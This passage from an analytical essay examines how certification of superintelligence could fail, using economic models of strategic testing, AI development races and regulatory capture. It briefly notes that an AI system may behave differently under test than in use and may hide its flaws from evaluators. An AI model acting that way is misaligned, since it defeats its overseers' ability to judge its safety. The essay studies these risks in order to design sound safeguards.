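Racing can't reduce testing if the certifier sees every result and holds to a fixed standard. In the testing example, suppose the certifier approves only products with less than a 4% chance of a flaw. Every firm then needs seven clean months of tests, however close its rivals are, and a firm that applied after one month would be rejected.

A race might then do some good. If seven teams could run the tests at the same time, a firm could gather the same evidence in one month, and competition would give it a reason to pay for the teams, as in the original patent race, where firms compete by spending more. But some tests can't be sped up. With more volunteers, the FDA still couldn't have learned any sooner what happened two months after vaccination, and some dangers in AI might likewise appear only after long use.

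The standard offers less protection if developers can hide results. In the example, a flawed product has a 13% chance of passing seven months of tests. If a developer secretly ran three seven-month series at once and submitted only a clean one, a flawed product would pass 35% of the time. A product with a clean record would then have an 8% chance of being flawed, but the certifier, knowing of only one series, would estimate 3%. A developer would gain from this only if certification were worth more to it than the damage it would suffer from a flaw. This is more likely when other people bear most of the damage.

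A developer that hid nothing could still try to influence who judges the evidence or how much they require. Until the certifier decides which tests count as proof of safety, an applicant in a hurry could argue that the tests it has already finished are enough.

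## How strict must the test be when the prize is very large?

Even a certifier that sees every result and never bends its standard will sometimes approve a bad product that passes its test by chance. If the prize is large enough, a developer might apply with a bad product in the hope that this happens. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) work out how strict a test must be to discourage this in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*. In their model, a company knows whether its drug works and the regulator doesn't. The regulator announces a test, and the company decides whether to pay for it.

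Suppose a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would earn $5 million on average (5% of $100 million), which is $5 million less than the trial costs. The company therefore doesn't run the trial, and every drug the regulator approves is effective.

If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would earn $50 million on average, or $40 million after costs, so it applies. Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for each effective one. On average, one of the 20 passes (20 × 0.05) for every 0.8 effective drugs that pass, so 56% of approved drugs don't work (1 ÷ 1.8). The test is as accurate as before, but the larger prize now attracts companies with ineffective drugs. The regulator could deter them again by making the test strict enough that only 0.5% of ineffective drugs pass,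 since a company applying with one would then lose $5 million on average.

### The cost-to-prize rule

If a test costs C, approval is worth R, and a bad product passes with probability α, a company with a bad product expects to gain αR − C from taking the test. To deter such companies, this gain must be negative, so the false-approval rate α must be less than C/R. In the example, the limit is 10% for the smaller prize and 1% for the larger one.

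*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) had already derived this rule, and an earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), explains the reasoning in detail. Good ideas are scarce, but almost anyone can come up with a bad one, so if testing bad ideas is profitable, they may far outnumber the good ones. With 100 ineffective drugs for each effective one, the share of approvals that go to ineffective drugs in the example would rise from 56% to 86%. The rule protects a regulator that doesn't know the ratio of ineffective to effective drugs.

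Tetenov shows that a regulator that could estimate the mix of good and bad applicants would choose a somewhat looser test. It would approve a few slightly harmful products so that it could approve good ones more often. This seems unwise for superintelligence, because the harm might not be slight. The mix would also be hard to estimate, since the regulator couldn't count the bad applicants that its test deterred.

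The rule allows a loose test for an average drug. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, puts the cost of final-stage trials at $119 million and the value of approval at about $802 million, which gives a limit of 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, so their limit is 2.7%.

Bates and colleagues compare three simplified versions of FDA procedure, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. The table shows what a company would gain on average by testing a drug it knew to be worthless.

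| Evidence required | Chance of passing | $1 billion prize | $10 billion prize | $100 billion prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stronger result | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The FDA rarely accepts evidence as weak as that in the last row, but it did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. Real companies also face deterrents that the calculation omits, such as lawsuits, reputational damage, and insurers that won't pay much for a doubtful drug.

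### A trillion-dollar prize

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety test for superintelligence costs $1 billion and certification is worth $1 trillion. A developer that knows its system is unsafe would then expect to lose money by taking the test only if the test passes less than 0.1% of unsafe systems. If it passed 5% of them, the developer could expect to earn $50 billion by spending $1 billion.

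The two-trial standard for drugs is already stricter than a 0.1% limit on false approvals, and meeting that limit needn't require an enormous amount of data. If a test averages many independent measurements with normally distributed errors, cutting the false-approval rate from 5% to 0.1% while still passing 80% of good products takes about 2.5 times as many measurements.

A strict test would deter few developers with safe systems, because an 80% chance of $1 trillion is well worth $1 billion. Strictness does more harm when the prize is small. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model companies that choose the size of their own trials, and show that too strict a test can keep good but less profitable drugs from being tested. They find that the usual 5% threshold fits median revenues in three major drug categories fairly well. In their model, a company that knows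 its drug is inferior runs the smallest trial allowed, because a small trial is cheap and leaves more to chance. A certifier would therefore need to set a minimum trial size.

The certifier would also have to count only the costs that a developer could avoid by not applying, because other costs don't discourage it from applying. If a developer would do $900 million of the testing anyway, only the other $100 million is a deterrent, and the limit falls to 0.01%. Money already spent on research doesn't count either.

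The first applicant may need a stricter test than later ones because it has more to gain. In the earlier licence game, the proof cost 30, and the first licence was worth 100 and the second 40. The limit would therefore be 30% (30/100) for the first licence and 75% (30/40) for the second.

### Repeated attempts

A false-approval rate applies to one attempt, and a developer might make several. Ten independent attempts at a 5% error rate give a 40% chance of at least one false approval (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A developer that can retry without limit will eventually pass, after an average of 20 attempts. At $10 million each, 20 attempts cost $200 million, which is worth paying for a $1 billion prize but not for a $100 million one.

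The cost-to-prize rule already allows for repeated attempts if each one costs the full price. As Tetenov points out, if one attempt loses money on average, so do many. With a 0.1% error rate, a developer with an unsafe system would need 1,000 attempts on average to pass. At $1 billion each, those attempts would cost as much as the $1 trillion prize.

Cheap retries undermine the rule. If the first attempt costs $1 billion and each repeat only $10 million, the limit for a repeat is 0.001%. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, reach a similar conclusion about researchers who test several claims at once. The standard for each claim should be stricter when the research costs the same however many claims they test, but it needs no adjustment when the cost rises in proportion to the number of claims.

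Applicants can also get extra chances within a single study by checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they look good. Bates and colleagues address this by having applicants pay for evidence in stages, under licences whose value grows with the evidence. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends their framework to experiments that change along the way.

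Even if retries are unprofitable, false approvals can accumulate across developers, some of whom may believe their unsafe systems are safe. At a 0.1% error rate, ten attempts with unsafe systems give a 1% chance of at least one false approval, and a hundred give 9.5%. Under general lifting, a single false approval would lift the ban for every developer, so the certifier would have to account for the total number of attempts when setting its error rate. It could forbid retries, but a test that passes 80% of safe systems would then permanently reject the other 20%.

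### Why the first to pass may have been lucky

The winner of an auction may have paid too much for the item, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated its value. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) uses this effect, the winner's curse, to introduce a related problem with decisions that affect everyone.

Safety tests can have a winner's curse. Suppose ten developers have equally safe systems, and each system's test score contains some random error. The best of the ten scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. If that score is the first to reach the certifier's threshold, the winning system will look safer than it is. The certifier can correct for this only if it knows how many other developers took the test.

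Optimism can have the same effect as luck, even among developers who care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take an action that affects everyone. If each member acts on their own judgment of what is best for everyone, the group will take the action more often than it should, because one overly optimistic member is enough. For example, if ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that an unsafe method is safe, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. A developer who makes this mistake is also likely to stop testing early and apply first.

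A certifier weakens this curse, since no developer can proceed on its own judgment. But the curse would return if several countries had their own certifiers and approval from any of them was enough. If two certifiers each had an independent 10% chance of approving an unsafe system, at least one would approve it 19% of the time, and both would approve it 1% of the time. The draft treaty gives the United States and China vetoes, which is similar to requiring both certifiers to approve. Requiring both also means rejecting more systems that are safe.

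*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't clearly support holding back whenever others disagree, which Bostrom and colleagues concede. This is a reasonable objection to a general rule of deference, but it is weaker here because people survived the mistakes in the historical record, so that record is a poor guide to a mistake that might kill them.

### When applicants aren't sure

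The cost-to-prize rule deters developers that know their systems are unsafe. But Bates and colleagues acknowledge that companies rarely know this much about their products, and a very large prize makes even a small chance of success worth pursuing.

Suppose a developer thinks there is only a 1% chance that its system is safe. The test costs $1 billion and passes 80% of safe systems and 0.1% of unsafe ones, and certification is worth $1 trillion whether or not the system is safe. On average, the developer earns $8 billion from the chance that its system is safe and passes, and about $1 billion from the chance that it is unsafe and passes. After paying for the test, it gains about $8 billion. If every applicant is in this position and has judged its chances correctly, 11% of certified systems will be unsafe. To reduce that share to one in a thousand, the certifier would need a false-approval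 rate of about 0.0008%, more than a hundred times stricter than the rule requires.

Tetenov proves that, under certain conditions, the rule still protects the public on average when applicants are unsure. In the model, more harmful products are less likely to pass the test, which might not be true of superintelligence. A system with a catastrophic flaw could do as well in tests as one with a minor flaw. The result can also fail if the best products are much more profitable than the rest. Tetenov gives an example in which a company finds it worthwhile to test an idea it thinks is 90% likely to be harmful, although the public would lose on average.

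The certifier may also learn very little from a developer's decision to apply. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) notes that a regulator that doesn't know applicants' beliefs can draw conclusions about the share of bad approvals only if applicants' actions reveal something about those beliefs. With a trillion-dollar prize, doubtful developers would apply as well as confident ones.

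Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does but is still unsure of its quality. The company can run up to two experiments, whose results the regulator also sees, before it applies or gives up. Companies with the most favourable private information and early results tend to apply first, so a quick application can reflect a good product as well as luck. The others withdraw or keep testing to improve their record. The regulator can deter applications for the worst products, but it can't separate products just below its standard from those just above, so it approves some it should reject and rejects some it should approve.

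The regulator's errors depend on how long a company tests and how much testing costs it. Testing is probably cheap for large companies, so those with weaker products can afford to continue, and the regulator puts more trust in early applications. It therefore makes more false approvals among large companies' products after brief testing. After long testing, it makes more false approvals among small companies' products, because a small company that has paid for repeated expensive experiments looks confident. False rejections are more common among small companies after brief testing and among large companies after long testing.

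Carpenter and Ting looked for these patterns in FDA approvals. In a sample of 196 drugs, they treated serious label changes as signs of a likely false approval. In a second sample of 1,071 drugs, they looked for those that companies had withdrawn from other rich countries or never sold in several of them. Among larger companies' drugs with long development times, those from more experienced companies had fewer apparent errors, as the model predicts. The evidence on short development times is mixed, and one of the supporting results rests on only 18 drugs.

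Carpenter and Ting's model also predicts that more expensive applications will lead to more false approvals, which seems to contradict the cost-to-prize rule. The results differ because the regulator in the models of Tetenov and of Bates and colleagues fixes its standard in advance and keeps to it, so a higher cost only discourages bad applicants. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the regulator decides after seeing who has applied, and it approves more readily because it takes a company's willingness to pay as a sign of quality.

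A 1992 US law offers a rough test of this prediction because it made applying less costly overall by speeding up FDA reviews. Probable false approvals became less common by one measure, though better detection of dangerous drugs might explain the change. An expensive application process would be a safeguard in certifying superintelligence only if the certifier didn't count the expense as evidence of safety.

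### When applicants can manipulate the evidence

This section has so far assumed that applicants take the test honestly and gamble on passing. But applicants can also cheat, as some carmakers did by installing software that reduced their vehicles' emissions during official tests but not on the road. An AI system may also behave differently in tests than in use, whether or not its developer intends it to.

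*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out the best test when an applicant can secretly alter what the test measures, at a cost that rises with the size of the alteration. It concludes that the pass mark should be higher than the standard the regulator cares about. For example, suppose a product is acceptable if its true score is at least 50, approval is worth 10 to the applicant, and each faked point costs 1. If the pass mark is 50, an applicant whose product has a true score of 45 can fake the missing points for 5 and come out 5 ahead. If the pass mark is 60, an applicant with an unacceptable product would have to fake more than 10 points, which would cost more than approval is worth. An applicant whose product has a true score of 55 would still fake the last five points, but the regulator would be content to approve that product because it is acceptable.

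This solution fails when the prize is large compared with the cost of cheating. If approval is worth 1,000 and the maximum score is 100, even a pass mark of 100 won't stop the developer of a product that deserves 49 from cheating, because faking a perfect score costs only 51. To make this unprofitable, the regulator could approve products with perfect scores only 5% of the time, but it would then reject nearly all the acceptable ones.

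Perez-Richet and Skreta find that when cheating is cheap, the best test rejects some acceptable products and approves some unacceptable ones whose makers haven't cheated. Makers of unacceptable products then have less reason to cheat, because they might win approval without it. For superintelligence, deliberately approving systems that had failed would be hard to defend. Detecting cheating is the better remedy, and in the model it is most useful when cheating is cheap. If cheating costs nothing, the regulator learns nothing useful from a test without detection.

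### Can anyone know the error rate?

All these calculations assume that the certifier knows how often an unsafe system would pass. In a drug trial, researchers assign patients to treatments at random, so statisticians can calculate how often a useless drug would appear to work by chance. Certifiers have no comparable calculation for a catastrophe that nobody has observed.

The most direct way to measure the error rate would be to run the test on many systems already known to be unsafe. If it caught 59 out of 59, the certifier could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 5% of such systems. To be equally confident that it missed fewer than 0.1%, the certifier would need to see it catch about 3,000 out of 3,000. Under a ban, researchers would have to use weaker models with planted flaws. But they could plant only flaws they had thought of, and a superintelligence might hide its flaws better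 than the weaker models do.

A flaw that the test can't detect could matter far more than the official error rate. Suppose the certifier calculates that its $1 billion test passes 0.1% of unsafe systems, but there is a 5% chance that the test can't detect the flaw that matters. The real chance that an unsafe system passes is then about 5.1%, and a developer that knew its system was unsafe could expect to earn $51 billion. Tightening the official rate to 0.01% would hardly change this, and neither would more data from the same test. Attempts would also no longer be independent, because any system with the undetectable flaw would pass every time.

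A second kind of test would help more. If it also cost $1 billion, the limit would rise to 0.2%. If the two tests had unrelated blind spots, an unsafe system would pass both about 0.26% of the time. A third such test would reduce this to about 0.013%, well below the new limit of 0.3%. But the tests might share blind spots, since researchers with similar ideas about what could go wrong would probably design all three.

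## Does a danger shared by all applicants slow the race?

In the last section's calculations, a developer loses nothing if the certifier approves its unsafe system. This is roughly true of drug companies, because a bad drug mainly harms patients. But a superintelligence that its developer couldn't control might destroy that developer and all its rivals, so even a selfish developer would have a reason to be careful. The strength of that reason depends on what the developer expects its rivals to do if it holds back.

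*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model, still cited in later work on AI races, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much a team minds losing.

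Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is 1 or more, teams take full precautions.

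When µ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams face an 80% chance. If teams mind losing half as much (e = 0.5), two teams take full precautions. A shared danger can therefore lead two rivals to take full precautions if neither minds losing too much or if cutting corners gains them little.

A small change to the model shows that a danger shared by all teams can restrain each team less than one that threatens only itself. Suppose two teams have µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5. With a shared danger, they choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Now suppose that a disaster would ruin only the team that caused it, and that the loser would get 0.5 whatever happened to the winner. The teams then choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. Sharing the danger doubles the chance of disaster here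 because the winner's AI can also ruin the loser. That happens half the time, so losing is worth only 0.25 on average, and each team tries harder to win.

An agreement that both teams take full precautions is also more valuable when the danger is shared. It would raise each team's expected gain from 0.375 under racing to 0.75. When the danger is private, it would raise the expected gain only from 0.625 to 0.75.

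### Racing towards a bad outcome

Firms may even race to build something that they would rather nobody built. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. They do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school.

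For example, suppose that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster whoever builds it, that every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and that the winner gains 100 otherwise. Winning is then worth −20 on average (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100), but sitting out while others race is worth −60, so a firm prefers to compete.

More competitors also make the race more dangerous, because firms shift more of the industry's resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also reduce the risk, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety, but above a critical number of firms it increases the risk.

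If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, but it is hard to make that commitment convincing. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita thinks this difficulty may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation, since common rules would relieve them of the pressure to keep up. For the same reason, developers might welcome a conditional ban even if they would never follow its terms alone.

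### When firms can respond to each other

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and can't react to their rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents what researchers know about making AI safe, rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger while both firms are below it. While the leader is above it, both firms face a hazard rate of disaster that may increase with the leader's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the leader pauses above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up, because the risky system still exists.

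The economists compare two strategies. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, two firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up while the leader slows down or stops, sometimes after extending its lead.

Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 10%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. If the hazard is below 5% a year, the firms find the extra growth worth the danger and can't sustain permanent pacing.

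If the hazard is between 5% and 10%, both firms would be better off pacing (slowing to the pace of safety), but constant racing and pacing are both equilibria. A leader that paces gives up half of the 20% growth that comes from its own progress. If its rival will race regardless, the leader avoids the danger only until the rival catches up, which is not worth losing 10% growth. If the hazard is above 10%, even this brief period of safety is worth the lost growth, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

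Firms are also more likely to pace if safety advances quickly or they care more about future profits. But restraint has to begin early, because even firms that follow the pacing strategy race forever if they start too far above the threshold. Waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing danger in the meantime.

In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both firms pacing. If either stops pacing, both race from then on. This requires each firm to notice quickly when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh examine the case where firms develop systems internally and reveal them only after a delay. A firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps the benefit of that lead once both are racing.

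With the figures above, a 6% hazard and a 12% discount rate, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is less than about three years. If the hazard is below 5%, they cannot sustain it however short the delay is, and if it is above 10%, they can sustain it however long the delay is. If the growth rate, hazard and discount rate were all ten times higher, the three-year limit would fall to less than four months. The economists suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

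Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information. With two teams, and with µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows the other's skill. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead, whereas teams without this information can't tell when cutting safety would be worthwhile. The results differ because teams in this model choose only once. A team that knows who is ahead can judge how much safety to give up, but teams can't respond to each other in the way that keeps firms pacing.

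Better information can have drawbacks even when firms can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a related race in which stopping is permanent and the danger ends when development does. If each firm would quickly notice that the other had stopped, each may wait for the other to stop first. If each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, both race until disaster happens.

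### How long would a careful takeoff last?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models three labs racing through a dangerous "takeoff" period. The period begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, while a fixed 5% goes to safety research. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

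In Gan's main scenario, racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint value would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%.

To explain the gap, Gan calculates how much accumulated hazard a month's delay must remove before a lab accepts it. Under the common rule, the delay must remove 0.25 percentage points to make up for later profits. A racing lab requires 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 again make up for later profits, and another 0.50 arise because the lab's delay protects all three labs but it counts only its own third of the benefit. The other 7.5 arise because delay reduces the lab's chance of winning the prize.

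The table shows the effect of removing each cause separately. The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race but count harm to the other labs | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
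| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs already count the harm to one another, removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The two causes reinforce each other because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm is more willing to take risks for the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, that average falls to 44%, and ignoring harm to other labs becomes the larger cause.

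These numbers describe assumed scenarios. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half of their computing power to capability research and sets the contest's strength to produce that result, so the contest's large share partly follows from this assumption. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes the assumed behaviour an equilibrium. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, but points out that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

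In this scenario, one lab slowing down alone achieves only 27% of the reduction in the chance of catastrophe that a rule binding all three labs would achieve. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of their computing power they spend on capability from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Rivals may instead respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is modest compared with what each lab earns without winning it. The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four.

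In this model, publishing every capability finding immediately would have the same effect as the common rule. All the labs would work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry closer to danger, so the lab would weigh all the hazard its work added against its own gain from speed. Gan acknowledges that real publication would fall short of this. Labs might publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

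Lifting the ban for all firms would similarly remove the contest, but in the earlier game it left each firm waiting for another to pay for the proof. This problem doesn't arise in Gan's model because labs bear no separate cost for contributing research.

### Do people behave this way?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests how people respond to a rival in a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a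 20% chance of being the last.

The company that went furthest won a prize worth £2, but a winner that had made unsafe choices risked losing all its earnings from the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of its choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, which the researchers had planned to compare, and the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, participants chose it 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in either of the other groups. Participants' general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices.

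The rival's behaviour was a better predictor of unsafe choices. After participants had played safe in one round, their odds of choosing unsafe in the next were about 84% higher if their rival had been unsafe than if the rival had also played safe. The analysis was exploratory, so the link may not be causal, but it is consistent with people matching a rival's risk-taking.

The evidence for the effect named in the title is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice, but this result was barely statistically significant and depended on which other factors the analysis included. After a round in which only the participant had been unsafe, the estimated odds of an unsafe choice rose with the lead.

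The experiment also did not test the effect of a shared danger. Only a winner could suffer the setback, whereas a developer that lost the race to superintelligence might be harmed too. A version in which one player's recklessness could wipe out both players' earnings would model the problem more closely.

### When a certifier sets the speed

In all these models, firms choose how fast to develop. A conditional ban would take that choice away until a certifier approved a system. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the certifier would have to keep every developer below the safety threshold. If it succeeded, developers would have no hazard to weigh against profit. But the firms in the model know exactly where the threshold is, while a certifier would have to estimate it from incomplete evidence. If it set the limit too high, developers could legally enter the dangerous region.

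A ban would also change how much work developers did on safety, which these two models of pace largely take as given. The threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. Under a conditional ban, developers could win the prize only by demonstrating safety, so they would have reason to spend much more on it. If that spending made the threshold rise faster, restraint would become easier to sustain. But the spending would have to produce real knowledge about safety, and developers might instead spend the money on evidence chosen mainly to satisfy the certifier.

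Requiring more safety work could reduce the danger much less if development speed is not also limited. Gan calculates that if every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, racing labs would raise the share they devote to capability from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4%. A certifier that kept control over the pace of development after granting a licence could prevent racing from cancelling part of the benefit.

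Gan's model can't show whether certification would work, because it relies on an estimate of how well a similar policy would work. The AI Futures Project judged that if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40%. Gan uses that estimate to set how quickly safety research reduces danger.

The result on hidden capabilities applies more directly to a conditional ban. A developer that secretly trained a forbidden system could gain a lead before anyone noticed, and rivals who suspected this might break the ban too. Inspectors would need to detect violations before the developer gained a lead worth having.

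Developers may also disagree about the danger. In the pacing example, suppose one firm believes the hazard above the threshold is 3% a year and the other believes it is 8%. The less worried firm will race. The other would prefer that both paced, but 8% is below the level at which slowing down is worthwhile against a rival that always races, so it races too. Under a ban, the more worried developer might also hurry to apply because it expects its rival to.

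A developer would have less reason to hurry, and would be more cautious about submitting a dangerous system, if it trusted the certifier to reject dangerous rivals. Suppose that certification is worth 100 to a developer if its system is safe, and that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200. If the developer expects no rival to be approved, it gains from applying only if it thinks its system has less than a 33% chance of causing a catastrophe. But if a rival has an equally dangerous system, holding back avoids the catastrophe only if the certifier rejects the rival. If the developer thinks the rival has a 50% chance of approval, it gains from applying with a system up to 50% likely to cause a catastrophe. If it thinks the rival has a 90% chance, that limit rises to 83%.

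## Can applicants capture the body that certifies them?

A developer can count on the certifier to reject dangerous rivals only if those rivals can't capture the certifier. Capture can be legal. An applicant might use political influence on a public agency, or choose and pay a private certifier that hopes for more of its business. The applicant might also know so much more than the certifier that it ends up designing its own tests.

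### Political influence

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Most economists had taken a more benign view of regulators, and Lancieri and Zingales (2022), in *Economic Regulation after George Stigler*, credit his article with a lasting effect on research and policy. Stigler's argument is that companies have far more reason to lobby than consumers do because each company has more at stake. In an example from Texas Politics, a University of Texas teaching site, a few extra dollars a month for electricity matter little to a household, but the utility has millions at stake.

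Even though superintelligence might put every citizen's life at stake, most people would probably leave the lobbying to others, because one citizen's letter would hardly affect the outcome. A developer hoping for a trillion-dollar licence could afford to lobby everyone with influence over the decision.

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, explains how a firm can get its way even when legislators want to protect the public. In their model, legislators rely on an agency to find out what the firm knows. The agency may find proof, which it can hide but not forge. The firm would pay the agency to hide the proof, up to the amount the firm would lose if it were revealed.

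Suppose an official discovers a flaw in an AI system, and approval is worth 100 to the developer. The developer can't hand over cash, but it can offer favours, such as a future job, that are worth a fifth of what it spends on them to the official. The official could then gain up to 20 by staying silent. Legislators could offer a reward of more than 20 for reporting flaws, or they could make approval less valuable. If approval were worth only 40, a reward of just over 8 would be enough.

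Laffont and Tirole find that the best response to the risk of capture includes reducing the stakes. In their model, only the firm knows how cheaply it can produce, so legislators let it keep less of any saving it makes. The firm then gains less by hiding its costs, but it also has less reason to be efficient. Rewarding officials for honesty could hardly work on its own if a licence were worth $1 trillion. Even if an official gained only a tenth of a cent from each dollar the developer spent, the developer could offer favours worth up to $1 billion to the official. Professional pride and the fear of prison would still restrain many officials.

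The model also implies that interest groups have more power when they gain from keeping legislators uninformed. If this carries over to certification, capture is more likely to cause false approvals than false rejections. The developer of an unsafe system needs an official to hide the evidence against it. An opponent trying to block a safe system would need the official to hide evidence of safety, but the developer could publish that evidence.

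A regulator may favour early entrants to protect its own reputation, as in Carpenter's model of drug approval, so favourable treatment doesn't prove capture.

### Certifiers that applicants choose and pay

A government might instead rely on private certifiers that charge for their work. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, models when such a certifier would refuse a bribe. Each period, a new seller arrives with a product worth between 0 and 1. Consumers learn its quality only by using it. The certifier can reveal the quality for a fee, or it can take a bribe to announce that the product is worth 1. If consumers catch the certifier lying, they never trust it again.

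Suppose testing costs nothing and the fee is 0.25. Sellers with products worth less than 0.5 don't pay for certification, so consumers offer 0.25, the average value of such products, for anything uncertified. Half of all sellers pay the fee, and the certifier earns 0.125 per period on average. The seller of a worthless product can get 0.25 without a certificate or 1 with a false one, so it would pay a bribe of up to 0.75, six times the certifier's profit per period. A certifier that values the bribe at its full amount stays honest only if its future business is worth at least six periods' profit today.

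If two certifiers shared the market at the same fee, each would earn half as much, and the future business would have to be worth 12 periods' profit. Strausz concludes that honest certification favours a single certifier with high fees. The fee may even have to exceed the one that would maximise a monopolist's profit. When the fee is higher, better products go uncertified, so uncertified products sell for more and a false certificate adds less to the price.

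Strausz thinks that reputation usually works and that capture is relatively rare. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after certifying the false accounts of the energy company Enron, a strong warning to other auditors. But reputation would be a weaker safeguard for superintelligence. Under general lifting, the first approval would end the ban, so the certifier would have no later applications to lose. Individual licences might bring only a handful more. Consumers in Strausz's model also discover a lie as soon as they use the product, whereas a flaw in a superintelligence could stay hidden for years or be discovered through a disaster.

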